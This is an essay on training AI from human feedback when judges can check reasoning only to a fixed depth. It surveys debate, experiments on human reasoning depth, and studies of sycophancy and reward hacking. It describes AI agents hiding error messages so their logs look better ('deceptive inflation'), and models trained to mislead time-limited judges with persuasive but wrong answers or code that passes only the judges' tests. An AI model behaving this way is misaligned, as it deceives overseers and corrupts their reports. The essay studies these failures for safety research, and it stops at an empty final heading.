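# Learning human values from feedback when human judgement reaches only a fixed depth

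## The question, and three ways in which human judgement is limited

Methods for learning from human feedback train an AI system on people's judgements of its work instead of a written goal. Developers use them when nobody can write the goal down. A program that plays Go can train on wins and losses, but one that answers email or runs part of a business has no such results to train on. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) points out that the objective in these cases exists only in the intentions of the person who wants the work done.

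In the common version, a person sees two outputs for the same request and picks the better one. Engineers use many such choices to fit a *reward model*, a network that takes an output and returns a number r, an estimate of how much people would like it. They usually fit it so that the chance of a person preferring output A to output B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give a 50 percent chance, and a two-point lead gives about 88 percent. The system in training, the *policy*, produces new outputs and the reward model scores them. Reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by reward) then shifts the policy towards outputs that score well. Because the reward model scores most of the outputs, the person needs to look at only a fraction of them. The person also doesn't need to know how to do the task, only whether the result is good.

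The *judge* is the person whose verdicts supply the training signal, or a weaker model standing in for that person. Several proposals try to extend what a judge can oversee. In amplification, a person answers a hard question with help from copies of an assistant. In recursive reward modelling, people evaluate each new system with help from assistants they have already trained. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before the judge. All of these still rely on human verdicts, so it matters how well they work when the human can follow reasoning only to a fixed depth. The answer depends a good deal on what "depth" means.

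### What people want and what they rate highly

The phrase *value learning* sets a higher bar than learning from ratings: the system should end up pursuing what people want, which may differ from what they rate highly. (The word is slippery. In reinforcement learning a "value" is a numerical forecast of future reward, while in discussions of alignment it is a moral or ethical principle, and the literature does not always keep the two apart, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, complains.)

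How far people's ratings diverge from what they want depends on the task. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, a task where the better answer is mostly just the one the reader prefers. Asking who is president is different, because the answer is a fact that the reader's preference can miss. An engineer's safety analysis of a bridge is more like the second case, since the client wants the bridge to stand but rates the analysis by whether it looks convincing. Training on such ratings rewards looking convincing, whether or not the analysis is right. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, lists two results already seen in ordinary feedback training, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task).

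Some of the gap has nothing to do with depth. Lambert notes that people's preferences drift as they label many examples, and that a reward model reduces a judgement with many aspects to one number. A depth limit causes a different sort of failure, in which the judge misses a flaw that they would care about and mark the work down for.

All these methods rest on the hope that evaluating is easier than producing. BlueDot Impact illustrates this with the Olympic 100 metres, where everyone can tell who won but very few could have run the race. Leike and colleagues explicitly assume this for "many tasks", not all, and note that checking a bare yes-or-no answer takes as much work as answering the question. They restore the assumption by having the user also ask for an explanation, which is typically easier to assess than to come up with. This is a reasonable repair, but it depends on the judge's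 ability to follow explanations.

### Three depth limits

A *depth limit* is the fixed point beyond which a judge's verdicts stop being reliable. It could be a limit on any of at least three things.

*Checking depth* is the number of steps of an argument that a judge can verify. Most people can add up a restaurant bill with eight items. Few can check a mortgage statement with 300 monthly lines, each computed from the line above, without making a mistake, even though no single line is harder than the bill.

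A judgement's *meta-level* is how far it is removed from the task. A diner can say whether the soup was good, and perhaps whether a critic's review of the soup was fair. But many people have no settled view on how much weight a newspaper should give to critics who eat for free. Abram Demski, an AI alignment theorist, has remarked that people can give explicit feedback at only a limited number of these levels.

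*Strategic level* is the number of rounds of "what does the other party expect of me" that a person works through. A driver hears on the radio that the motorway is jammed and takes the back road. A driver who thinks one round further expects everybody with a radio to do that, and stays on the motorway. A driver who thinks one round further still may take the back road after all. Strategic level matters in training even if the policy has no intentions, because reinforcement learning selects for outputs that get past the judge's usual checks. A judge who never considers which outputs this process favours will keep looking in places where errors no longer turn up.

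A person can be strong in one of these and weak in another. A bookkeeper who can follow a long ledger may have no idea how to weigh two auditors who disagree, and a good poker player may be unable to follow a five-line proof. Some experimental evidence comes from a game in which everyone names a number between 0 and 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. Each further round of reasoning about the other players lowers the guess towards zero. Bühren and Frank (2012), in *Chess Players Performance Beyond 64Squares*, tested more than 6,000 chess players and found that Grandmasters played this game very much like other people, even when they faced only players of about their own strength. Bühren and Frank conclude that chess skill is specific to chess.

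This is weaker evidence than it looks. ChessBase, in *6000 chess players took part in our beauty contest*, cites psychological research in which excellent players did not calculate markedly deeper than amateurs, so we can't simply say that Grandmasters calculate very deeply at the board and shallowly about people. The experiment does show that chess expertise fails to carry over to strategic level, but not that the underlying abilities are unrelated. Gill, Knepper and colleagues (2024), in *How Cognitive Skills Affect Strategic Behavior*, found that cognitive ability and good judgement both predict higher-level play in the same game. They also found that people with better judgement choose zero less often, which fits the game because zero is the textbook solution but wins only if the other players reach it too. The three limits are therefore probably correlated, but we can't infer a judge's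 strategic level from a record of careful checking.

### Plans, objections and replies

Judges rarely work through an argument alone, and help from others changes what they can settle. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks into levels. At the lowest level, a person can demonstrate the task. At the next, a person cannot do the task but can judge the result, such as a backflip by a robot with an unfamiliar body. At higher levels, the work has flaws too subtle for the person to notice unless somebody points them out. The objection may then have a flaw of its own, and so on.

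Their example is a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. At each stage a listener could feel sure of the answer and be wrong. What makes a plan good, on this picture, is a pattern: *there is a plan such that for every objection there is a reply*. In symbols, with H for the judge's final check on question q:

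∃ plan ∀ objection ∃ reply: H(q, plan, objection, reply) = yes

The signs ∃ ("there is") and ∀ ("for every") are quantifiers. They alternate here, and their order matters. "For every objection there is a reply" lets the reply depend on the objection, whereas "there is a reply that meets every objection" is a much stronger claim, which few plans could satisfy. Pass and Sivakumar (2009) read such formulas as a game in *Polynomial Hierarchy*. Each "there is" is a move by the player defending the claim, each "for every" is a move by the opponent, and the claim is true if the defender has a winning strategy.

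Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, sorts problems by the number of alternations they need. The class P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the problem's size (such as n² or n³, but not 2ⁿ). NP contains the problems where every "yes" answer has a certificate that such an algorithm can check. Lance Fortnow's example, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), is a search for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows how to find one significantly faster than by trying all the groups.

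A second quantifier allows questions such as whether there is a shorter formula that agrees with a given logical formula on every input, an example from Pass and Sivakumar. Producing the shorter formula is no longer enough, because the claim that it agrees on *every* input still has to be defended. The *polynomial hierarchy* contains all the problems that need some fixed number of alternations, a number that doesn't grow with the problem. In PSPACE the number of alternations may grow with the problem. Equivalently, PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

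| Moves | Form | Class | What the judge does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P | Answers alone |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | Checks an answer that somebody supplies |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | Checks an answer against an objection |
| n, fixed | ∃x ∀y ∃z … H | ΣₙP, a level of the polynomial hierarchy | Checks the end of an exchange of n moves |
| Growing with the problem | ∃x ∀y ∃z … H | PSPACE | Checks the end of an exchange as long as the problem requires |

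Go illustrates the last line. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes a version played on an n × n board that ends after n² rounds, and deciding whether the first player can force a win in it is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. A game lasts 25 rounds on a 5 × 5 board and 361 on a 19 × 19 board. A player who can look exactly six moves ahead has a fixed depth, and for any fixed depth, a large enough board makes the game longer than the player can look ahead.

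Irving and colleagues match the zero-move case to learning from demonstrations and the one-move case to reinforcement learning from a judge's verdicts. They also prove that debate with perfect play can decide any problem in PSPACE with a polynomial-time judge.

The analogy assumes that each of these classes is larger than the one below it, which nobody has proved for any of them. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that most computer scientists believe P and NP differ, but the question was still open in December 2026, and Fortnow does not expect a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". If the hierarchy collapsed at some level k, which few people expect, games of any fixed length above k would be no harder than games of k rounds.

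A proof either way might also matter less to training than one would think. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, or the two could differ while practical solvers work well on the cases people care about. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, add that an AI system's advantage over people probably comes much more from what it has learned about the world than from solving worst-case search problems. The classes are best taken as a guide to what each further alternation could add, not as a measure of any actual judge.

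### A report with one hidden error

A hypothetical case shows the effect of judging only to a fixed depth. A health department asks an AI system whether text-message reminders raise attendance at vaccination appointments. The exchange that follows could have four moves.

1. The report: yes. In a trial with 1,000 patients, attendance was 68 percent with reminders and 60 percent without, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred.
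2. An objection: the trial assigned whole clinics to reminders, 20 clinics with 50 patients each, and the analysis treated the patients as 1,000 independent cases. Patients at one clinic resemble each other. Allow for that, and chance would produce such a gap more than one time in ten.
3. A reply: the clinics were alike to begin with. A table in the report gives attendance before the trial as 61 percent in both groups, so no allowance is necessary.
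4. A rejoinder: that table compares the averages of two groups of ten clinics. Inside each group, attendance at single clinics ran from 45 to 78 percent.

The error is real, and the trial does not support the report's conclusion. Suppose a judge of depth n can take in the first n moves and accepts the last one if it sounds right. A judge of depth one checks the percentages, finds them correct and accepts the report. A judge of depth two also hears about the clinics and rejects the report. A judge of depth three also checks the table, finds the 61 percent in both columns and accepts the report.

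So judgement did not improve steadily with depth. The judge of depth two was right only because the objection happened to be good. If the analysis had been correct and the objection spurious, the same judge would have rejected a good report. Irving and colleagues address this in their holiday example with a stopping rule. The exchange continues until one side resigns because it no longer believes that another statement would change the listener's mind, even if the listener feels able to decide sooner. A judge with a fixed limit cannot always wait for a resignation, so whoever makes the last move within the limit has the advantage.

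Depth in this case is the meta-level of the judge's verdict, which may be on the report, on a criticism of it, or on a defence against that criticism. The other two limits apply to the same report. A judge who tried to find the error without help would have to check the analysis script, perhaps 600 lines with one wrong assumption, and would reach the limit of their checking depth. If judges in this department always verify the percentages but never ask how the trial assigned its patients, training will remove errors in the percentages but not in the design. Only a judge who thinks a round ahead will anticipate this and check the design first.

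### When a scheme is sound

A training scheme is *sound* for a given depth limit if the right answer wins, or the system learns it, even though the judge is reliable only within that limit. A scheme may be sound for a judge with little checking depth but fail for one with a low strategic level.

Lechner and colleagues separate the two achievements joined by "or" in that definition. To define winning, they model the judge as a verifier that reads a question and a debate and returns a label. The verifier validates a rule for answering questions if, for each question, the label the rule assigns is the only one with a winning strategy: an opening argument such that for every response there is a further argument, and so on to the end, after which the verifier returns that label. This is the alternating pattern again, and it guarantees that the right answer *can* win. It does not guarantee that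 the debaters will find the winning arguments, since in training they do not know the verifier and receive only one verdict per question. Lechner and colleagues construct cases in which opposed debaters cannot learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a constant number of mistakes. They also show that a few wrong verdicts can cause far more wrong answers.

Both achievements assume there is a right answer, but it is not obvious what makes an answer right when the question is what people want. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher and one of Leike's co-authors, finds it useful to separate *defining* what we want by some idealised process from *approximating* that process with something we can run. His working definition is whatever a person would decide if they could think for as long as they liked. HCH, an imagined tree of people who each consult further people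 for a short time, is a rival definition. Amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate are methods of approximation. Krueger thinks they should produce within seconds the same decision that the person would reach after billions of years of deliberation.

The jobs may not be so easy to separate. A person who deliberates for a very long time with an AI system present may reach conclusions the system led them to, so the definition has to say what counts as manipulation, which is itself a question about values. Krueger assumes for the sake of argument that a tolerable specification exists, but he worries about testing. Researchers can compare an approximation with the real process only on questions that people settle quickly, and then have to hope that the agreement extends to questions that would take people aeons. He imagines two copies of himself, one deciding with AI helpers and one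 without, who reach different conclusions. He would be more inclined to trust the copy without helpers, because the helpers may have influenced the other in undesirable ways. But on a question beyond the depth limit, the unaided copy would stop deliberating too early.

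## How many levels of reasoning people manage in experiments

Psychologists and economists have measured how many levels of reasoning people manage, and their results range from about one to seven. The results differ partly because in some tasks people follow a chain of thoughts that someone else has set out, while in others they have to build the chain themselves.

### Guessing two thirds of the average

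The number game in which Grandmasters played much like other people is also a standard measure of strategic level. In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) ran it with 67 people in four groups. The players could not talk to one another, and the winner got 20 Deutschmarks, about $13.

A player who has no idea what the others will do might expect their numbers to average 50, so the best guess is two thirds of 50, or 33. If everybody reasons that way, the average will be 33 and the best guess is 22. Another round of the same reasoning gives 15. After n rounds the guess is 50 × (2/3)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

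The average guess was 36.7 and the median was 33. Nobody chose zero. Almost half of the guesses fell near 33 or 22, and fewer than about one in ten reflected three or more rounds of reasoning. Nagel also ran versions with multipliers of a half and four thirds. The guesses changed with the multiplier and again clustered one or two steps from 50, so a liking for the number 33 does not by itself explain the first result.

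Two thirds of 36.7 is 24.5, so a guess of about 25 was the best reply to the guesses people made. A player who reasoned for ten rounds and guessed 1 would have lost. This makes the game an awkward test of ability, because someone who can reason for ten rounds should still stop early if they expect other people to stop after one or two.

Each group played four times and saw the results after every round. By the fourth round, the groups' medians had dropped from between 28 and 35 to between 3 and 10. This drop doesn't necessarily mean that players reasoned more deeply, because after the first round they had a better starting point than 50, the previous round's average. In one group the first average was 37.7. Two steps down from there is 16.8, and the group's next median was 17. Counted from these starting points, the most common choice across all four groups was two steps in every round.

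Nagel concludes that reasoning did not deepen with practice. This is fair for the most common choice, but the share of guesses about three steps below the previous round's average rose from 12 percent in the second round to 25 percent in the fourth. Nagel prefers a simpler explanation, in which players who had guessed too high a fraction of the previous average chose a lower fraction the next time, and those who had guessed too low a fraction chose a higher one. About 73 percent of the adjustments fit this rule. A judge could improve in the same way, by learning from past mistakes where to look, without thinking about what the other side expects.

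### The cognitive hierarchy model

Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, put a number on how far a whole group of players reasons. In their model, players at step 0 choose at random. A player at step k makes the best choice against a mixture of players at steps 0 to k − 1, and believes that nobody else reasons as far as they do. The share of players at step k is

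f(k) = e^(−τ) τᵏ / k!

where τ (tau) is the average number of steps and k! is 1 × 2 × … × k. This is the Poisson distribution, which statisticians also use for counts such as phone calls per hour. Players know the true proportions of everyone below them. A player at step 2 therefore takes the share of step-0 players to be f(0) / (f(0) + f(1)).

With τ = 1.5, that share is 40 percent. A two-step player expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses two thirds of that, 26.7. The same calculation gives the rest of the table.

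| Steps | Share of players | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | Random, averaging 50 |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 23.9 |
| 4 or more | 7% | Between 22 and 23 |

The guesses hardly change after the second step, so people who stop there may be able to reason further but see little to gain from it.

Across 24 versions of the guessing game, the estimates of τ have a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30. (The paper's introduction calls 1.61 the median, but it is the mean of the individual estimates.) In five further sets of games with quite different rules, the median of 60 estimates is 1.55. Camerer and colleagues suggest 1.5 as a reasonable default for a new game.

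The default does not reflect large differences between groups. The estimated level of reasoning was 1.0 for a group of chief executives, 1.1 for a group of 80-year-olds, 3.0 for students at the California Institute of Technology and 3.7 for game theorists. In a version of the game with a textbook solution of 72, the estimate roughly doubled when the stakes rose from one dollar a round to four, but only 14 people played for the higher stakes and the confidence intervals overlap. Players also sometimes reasoned further when the experimenters had them write down what they expected others to do. A feedback form could easily use the same method by asking each judge what a system trained on their past verdicts would try next.

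In the model, Camerer and colleagues assume that each person believes nobody else thinks as far ahead as they do. They base this on evidence that people are overconfident about their relative skill. If judges also believe this, they will get no warning when they reach their strategic limit, and a judge who has allowed for the obvious tricks will feel that they have allowed for everything.

### When conventions replace reasoning

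Human play looks less shallow in the cooperative card game Hanabi, where players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on hints about colour or rank to play cards in the right order. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, calculated how often each play should fail if players took the hints literally, then subtracted how often such plays actually failed. The difference, in percentage points, indicates how much players read into a hint beyond its literal content.

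One study compared people with a series of five AI agents. In training, the first agent learned to take hints literally, and each later agent learned to interpret hints as if they came from the one before it. The difference rose from 1.6 points for the first agent to 21.7 for the fifth, and was 26.2 in 425 games between people.

If people reason for one to three steps, they should resemble the lower agents. Fukushima and Puphal tried to describe the human results as a mixture of the five agents, with a single τ setting the proportions, much as in the cognitive hierarchy model. The best-fitting τ was the highest value they had allowed, so they could not estimate a depth. In 16 of 20 kinds of situation, people were above every agent.

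The biggest differences came from hints that point to a card other than the one they describe. After a colour hint about one card, people sometimes played another card they had no hint about. On a literal reading of the hints, 69.6 percent of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7 percent did.

The likely explanation is that the players belong to an online community that writes down and teaches its conventions. Near-strangers from this community still scored 22.1 points, which suggests that they already knew the same conventions. Players who share conventions don't have to work out during a game what their partner thinks they are thinking. Fukushima and Puphal therefore see no conflict with the findings of one to three steps, which concern reasoning on the spot in unfamiliar situations. They also caution that the agents' levels do not exactly match those of the cognitive hierarchy model.

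Judges could have something similar, such as a written guide to the ways reports mislead. This could make up for a low strategic level, but only until training produces reports that mislead in a way the guide doesn't cover.

### Beliefs about beliefs in stories

Psychologists have also tested how many beliefs people can nest inside one another. Participants hear or read a short story and then say whether statements about it are true. They can easily say whether Sam wanted to buy a stamp, but need more care to say whether Henry knew that Sam believed that he knew where the post office was. The number of nested mental states is the *order of intentionality*. The count often starts with the participant's own knowledge, which makes the statement about Sam second-order and the one about Henry fourth-order. Memory questions with the same number of plain facts help researchers distinguish people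 who lose track of the beliefs from people who forget the story.

Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023) note in *Is recursive "mindreading" really an exception to limitations on recursive thinking?* that experiments commonly find people can manage five levels of recursive mindreading, compared with one or two in other kinds of recursive thinking. In *The ease and extent of recursive mindreading, across implicit and explicit tasks*, O'Grady, Kliesch and colleagues (2015) found that people could manage at least seven levels, perhaps more easily when they watched people interact than when they read a description. *Does reading words help you to read minds?* replicates the seven-level result with both the original method and a stricter one.

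Wilson and colleagues doubted that the usual tasks measure this ability properly, so they revised them. In a study with 76 people, 80 percent of answers at level five were correct on the original tasks and 17 percent on the revised ones. Moderate bonuses for good performance made no difference. In a second study, with 74 people, accuracy at level five was 15 percent without bonuses and 45 percent when participants got large bonuses, unlimited time and a strategy for working through the nesting. Because participants got all three together, we can't tell which of them mattered.

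I would not put the seven levels of the story tasks and the two steps of the guessing game on one scale.

 

A reader of a story only has to keep track of the beliefs it describes, while a player in the guessing game has to work them out and has good reason to stop reasoning further once other people stop. Judging an AI system's work is more like the guessing game, since nobody gives the judge a list of the habits that training has exploited.

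### Critiques of critiques

Experimenters have studied meta-level less. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, start from the idea that evaluating something is easier than producing it. Because a critique is also something a person produces, they reason that criticising a critique should be easier than writing one, and that the same should hold at each further order. With a long mathematical proof, for instance, the first critic has already picked out the steps that matter.

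Thirty-two people with bachelor's degrees worked on sets of 64 multiple-choice questions, with up to 20 minutes for each question at each stage. Some people only answered the questions. A first-order critic read two answers, with their reasoning, and wrote a critique. A second-order critic also read two of these critiques, and a third-order critic read all of this plus two second-order critiques. Every critic also answered the original question, and the scores below are the percentages of these answers that were correct.

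| Questions and author of the material | No critique | First order | Second order | Third order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, people | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 93.8 |
| English, people | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 67.2 |
| Harder mathematics, smaller AI model | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Harder mathematics, larger AI model | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| Harder English, smaller AI model | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
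| Harder English, larger AI model | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

The mathematics questions come from the Gaokao, China's university entrance exam, and the AI models are two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. With human-written material, accuracy rose at every order. It also rose on three other sets of questions, where the experiment stopped at the second order. With AI-written material, accuracy fell from the second order to the third in three of the four conditions.

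The falls in accuracy are too small to show that people reach their limit at the third order when an AI system wrote the material. One question out of 64 equals 1.6 percentage points, so the three falls amount to one, three and two questions, and the rise in the fourth condition to five. A person whose true accuracy is 70 percent would typically score three or four questions above or below that level by luck. The third-order gains with human-written material, of two and four questions, are no larger than that. The AI-written sets also used harder questions, so the conditions differed in difficulty as well as in who wrote the material.

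The gains from first-order critiques are larger, but some of them come from having more people work on a question. Wen and colleagues therefore compared second-order critics with a majority vote among first-order critics, at about the same total effort. The second-order critics scored higher in mathematics (90.6 percent against 86.6), but the two methods were nearly equal in English (60.9 against 60.8) and equal in Chinese reading (both 84.4).

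A bigger problem is that the scores don't isolate the ability to tell whether a critique of a critique is fair, which a judge would need when they can't answer the original question themselves. A third-order critic could use the question, two answers and four critiques to solve the problem afresh. The instructions to annotators even include, as a model of good work, a second-order critique whose writer finds one critic's reasoning insufficient but chooses option B mainly because B is clearly the right answer. That is a sensible way to answer an exam question, but it means judging the answer rather than the critique. The experiment does show that people often answer better with several layers of discussion in front of them.

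Wen and colleagues also had AI models critique their own work, with little success. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 mostly went along with two answers that agreed, and did little better than chance when they differed. Its own answer was right 98.4 percent of the time after it read two right answers, 1.1 percent after two wrong ones, and 55.5 percent after one of each. The figures at the third order were similar. Google's Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, was right in 13.6 percent of cases after two wrong answers, but in only 2.7 percent after two wrong second-order critiques. Both are small models from 2024 without special training as critics, so these results don't establish limits for current systems.

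Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, came closer to a direct test of verdicts on critiques. They had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers, some written by human reviewers and some by AI systems. The scientists decided whether each criticism was correct, then whether it mattered, then whether the evidence for it was sufficient. This took 469 hours, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism. Experts can evidently give such verdicts in large numbers, but the study had no answer key, so nobody knows how often the verdicts were right.

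### No universal number

These results support a limit that varies with the task, the help available and the judge's training, rather than a single number for people in general. When Abram Demski and Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, discuss a judge whose feedback fails at level six, they assume that number for the sake of argument. Developers would have to measure the limit on the work their judges will actually see, with the help they will have.

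Designers of a feedback scheme would also need to know how the depth of reasoning varies between people, not only its average. In the cognitive hierarchy model with τ = 1.5, where players reason for 1.5 steps on average, fewer than half reason for two steps or more. A scheme that needs every judge to think two steps ahead would fail with most judges.

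## Learning directly from a limited judge's ratings

In plain reward learning, nobody points out flaws to the judge, so anything deeper than the judge can check does not affect the training signal. We can work out exactly what a learner converges to here.

The formula that engineers use to fit a reward model is also an assumption about how people choose. Statisticians know it as the Bradley–Terry model. In research on inferring goals from behaviour it goes by the name of Boltzmann rationality, usually with one more parameter:

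P(judge picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(v(A) − v(B))))

Here v is what an output seems worth to the judge, and β is how consistently the judge acts on it. At β = 0 the judge chooses at random, and at a high β the judge almost always picks whichever output looks better. The examples below use β = 1.

The formula can also be inverted to infer scores from choices. If the judge picks A over B with frequency p, then v(A) − v(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)) / β. With enough comparisons, a learner can recover the gap between any two outputs, and so all the scores up to an added constant that doesn't affect which output is best. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) points out that this guarantee assumes the judge sees everything.

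### A flaw at step k + 1

A judge compares two answers to the same question. One is sound and worth 1.0. The other reads slightly better but contains a wrong step that ruins it, so it is worth −0.8. A judge who found the wrong step would prefer the sound answer about 86 percent of the time. But if the wrong step is number k + 1 and the judge checks only the first k, the flawed answer looks worth 1.2 to them, and they prefer it 1 / (1 + e^(−0.2)) ≈ 55 percent of the time.

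The flawed answer has about an 82 percent chance of having won a majority after 100 comparisons, and a 99.9 percent chance after 1,000. After 10,000, the learner estimates the gap at 0.2, give or take 0.02. The reward model predicts this judge's ratings very well, but more ratings from this judge, or from others with the same limit, only increase the learner's confidence in the wrong ranking.

Training can greatly amplify a preference of 55 percent. Developers usually train a policy to earn reward but penalise it for moving far from where it started. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the known solution to this problem: the best policy multiplies the original probability of each output by e^(s × reward), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. The number s measures how hard training pushes towards reward. If the original policy gave the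 flawed answer 10 percent of the time and the sound one 90 percent, the result is as follows.

| Training strength s | Flawed answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 45% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 30 | 98% |

So a judge who was close to indifferent can end up with a system that almost never gives the right answer.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Carelessness has a different effect. Suppose another judge finds the wrong step but clicks the wrong button in a fifth of all comparisons. They then choose the sound answer 71 percent of the time instead of 86, and the learned gap shrinks from 1.8 to about 0.9. The learner still ranks the sound answer higher, and more data makes it more certain of that ranking.

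This depends on the judge being equally careless in every comparison. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that equal attention everywhere only rescales the scores, while uneven attention can produce choices that no set of scores fits. Suppose a judge carefully compares A with B and B with C, and each comparison implies a gap of 2. The gap between A and C should then be 4, but if the judge skims that comparison, their choices may imply a gap of 1. A depth limit probably makes attention uneven, since judges check a smaller part of long answers than of short ones.

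Collecting more ratings does not remove a judge's systematic errors. Shapira and colleagues assume infinitely many ratings and perfect optimisation, and derive the condition under which training still makes an unwanted trait more common. With gentle training, the trait becomes more common if outputs with it receive a higher average reward than outputs without it. With strong training, the averages no longer determine the result, because a few outputs with extremely high rewards can outweigh the rest. The effect scales with p(1 − p), where p is how often the original policy shows the trait, so training does little to amplify a mistake that the policy almost never makes.

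Shapira and colleagues tested this on sycophancy, using questions in which the user states a false belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. When they then picked the highest-scoring of N answers, agreement became more common on those questions as N grew, and less common on the rest. Optimisation therefore made answers more accurate on most questions, but identifying those questions requires knowing the right answers.

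They also propose fixing this by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. They prove that the right penalty prevents the increase with the smallest possible change to the trained policy, but it requires a reliable detector of agreement. For a flaw at step k + 1, developers would need a detector of flaws that the judge can't find, and if they had one, they would have little need for the judge's ratings to catch those flaws.

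The pattern also appears outside sycophancy. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy alone against a weaker AI judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) collects related findings from other areas, including that image classifiers exaggerate the links between gender and activity in their training photographs.

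### When the judge sees only part of the work

Lang and colleagues studied a judge who sees only part of what an AI system did, such as a log file, and forms a belief about the rest. They proved that ordinary training then favours the policy that looks best given the judge's beliefs. Their theory also covers a judge who can check only to a fixed depth, if we treat the first k steps as the part the judge sees.

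In their main example, an agent installs software while the user reads the log, and the agent can suppress error messages. Suppose, with values invented for illustration, that the user values a successful installation at 5, a failure with an error message at −5 and a concealed failure at −6. If the program doesn't appear in the log at all, the agent may have concealed a failure, or it may have skipped the step, which the user values at 0. A user who thinks concealment is 20 percent likely rates this log at −1.2. That is much higher than the −5 for a visible error, so training teaches the agent to hide its errors. Showing the error would score higher only if the user thought concealment was more than five-sixths likely.

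Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The trained policy looks better than the truly best policy, and the judge overrates it more. The opposite failure is *overjustification*, in which the judge underrates the trained policy less than the best one, but the trained policy does a worse job. An agent facing a very suspicious user might switch on a long, detailed log that the user dislikes reading, to prove that it did the work. When the judge can check only to a limited depth, a policy might overjustify by giving a five-step argument for a modest conclusion when a forty-step argument would have supported a more useful one.

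Suppose the same behaviour always produces the same log, and training would reject a truly best policy but choose one that isn't truly best. Compared with the rejected policy, the chosen one must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

If a judge knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly from that, appearance and value would match, because the judge could estimate the policy's value without looking at any output. In principle, a judge could therefore make up for poor checking depth by anticipating the policy, but this would take much more than the one to three rounds of strategic reasoning that people usually manage.

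### People with three minutes to decide

The best-known experiment with human judges is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024). They trained two small language models, each with about seven billion parameters. One answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program.

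| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, points | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The programming task nearly isolates the effect of limited checking depth. In a pilot study, judges wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so training rewarded programs that passed the two easiest of about 34 tests in the dataset. After training, some wrong programs passed every test the judges wrote, even though the policy had never been trained on those tests. The wrong programs also became harder to read.

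More recent work has weakened this evidence considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the reward models for the story task never received the story, so they could reward an argument only for how it sounded. The code also cut the policy's stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions became unanswerable. Chandna and colleagues re-ran the setting that used general chatbot ratings, with full stories, a newer model and some smaller fixes. Training then raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent, and the reward hacking disappeared.

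They re-ran only that setting and did not repeat the study with human judges. When they cut the text again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but the hacking did not return, so missing text can't be the whole explanation. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that this experiment shows how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

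I would still count the story result as evidence about an extreme case.

A reward model that can't see the story effectively has a checking depth of zero, and training against it made the policy more persuasive but no more accurate. That fits the theory but is weak evidence about judges who can check most of what matters. The programming result is more relevant because its reward was deliberately shallow, to match judges who run only a few tests. But the experiment's code also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems and capped the length of the programs, which could explain some of the unreadable programs.

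### Whether ratings can reveal the limit

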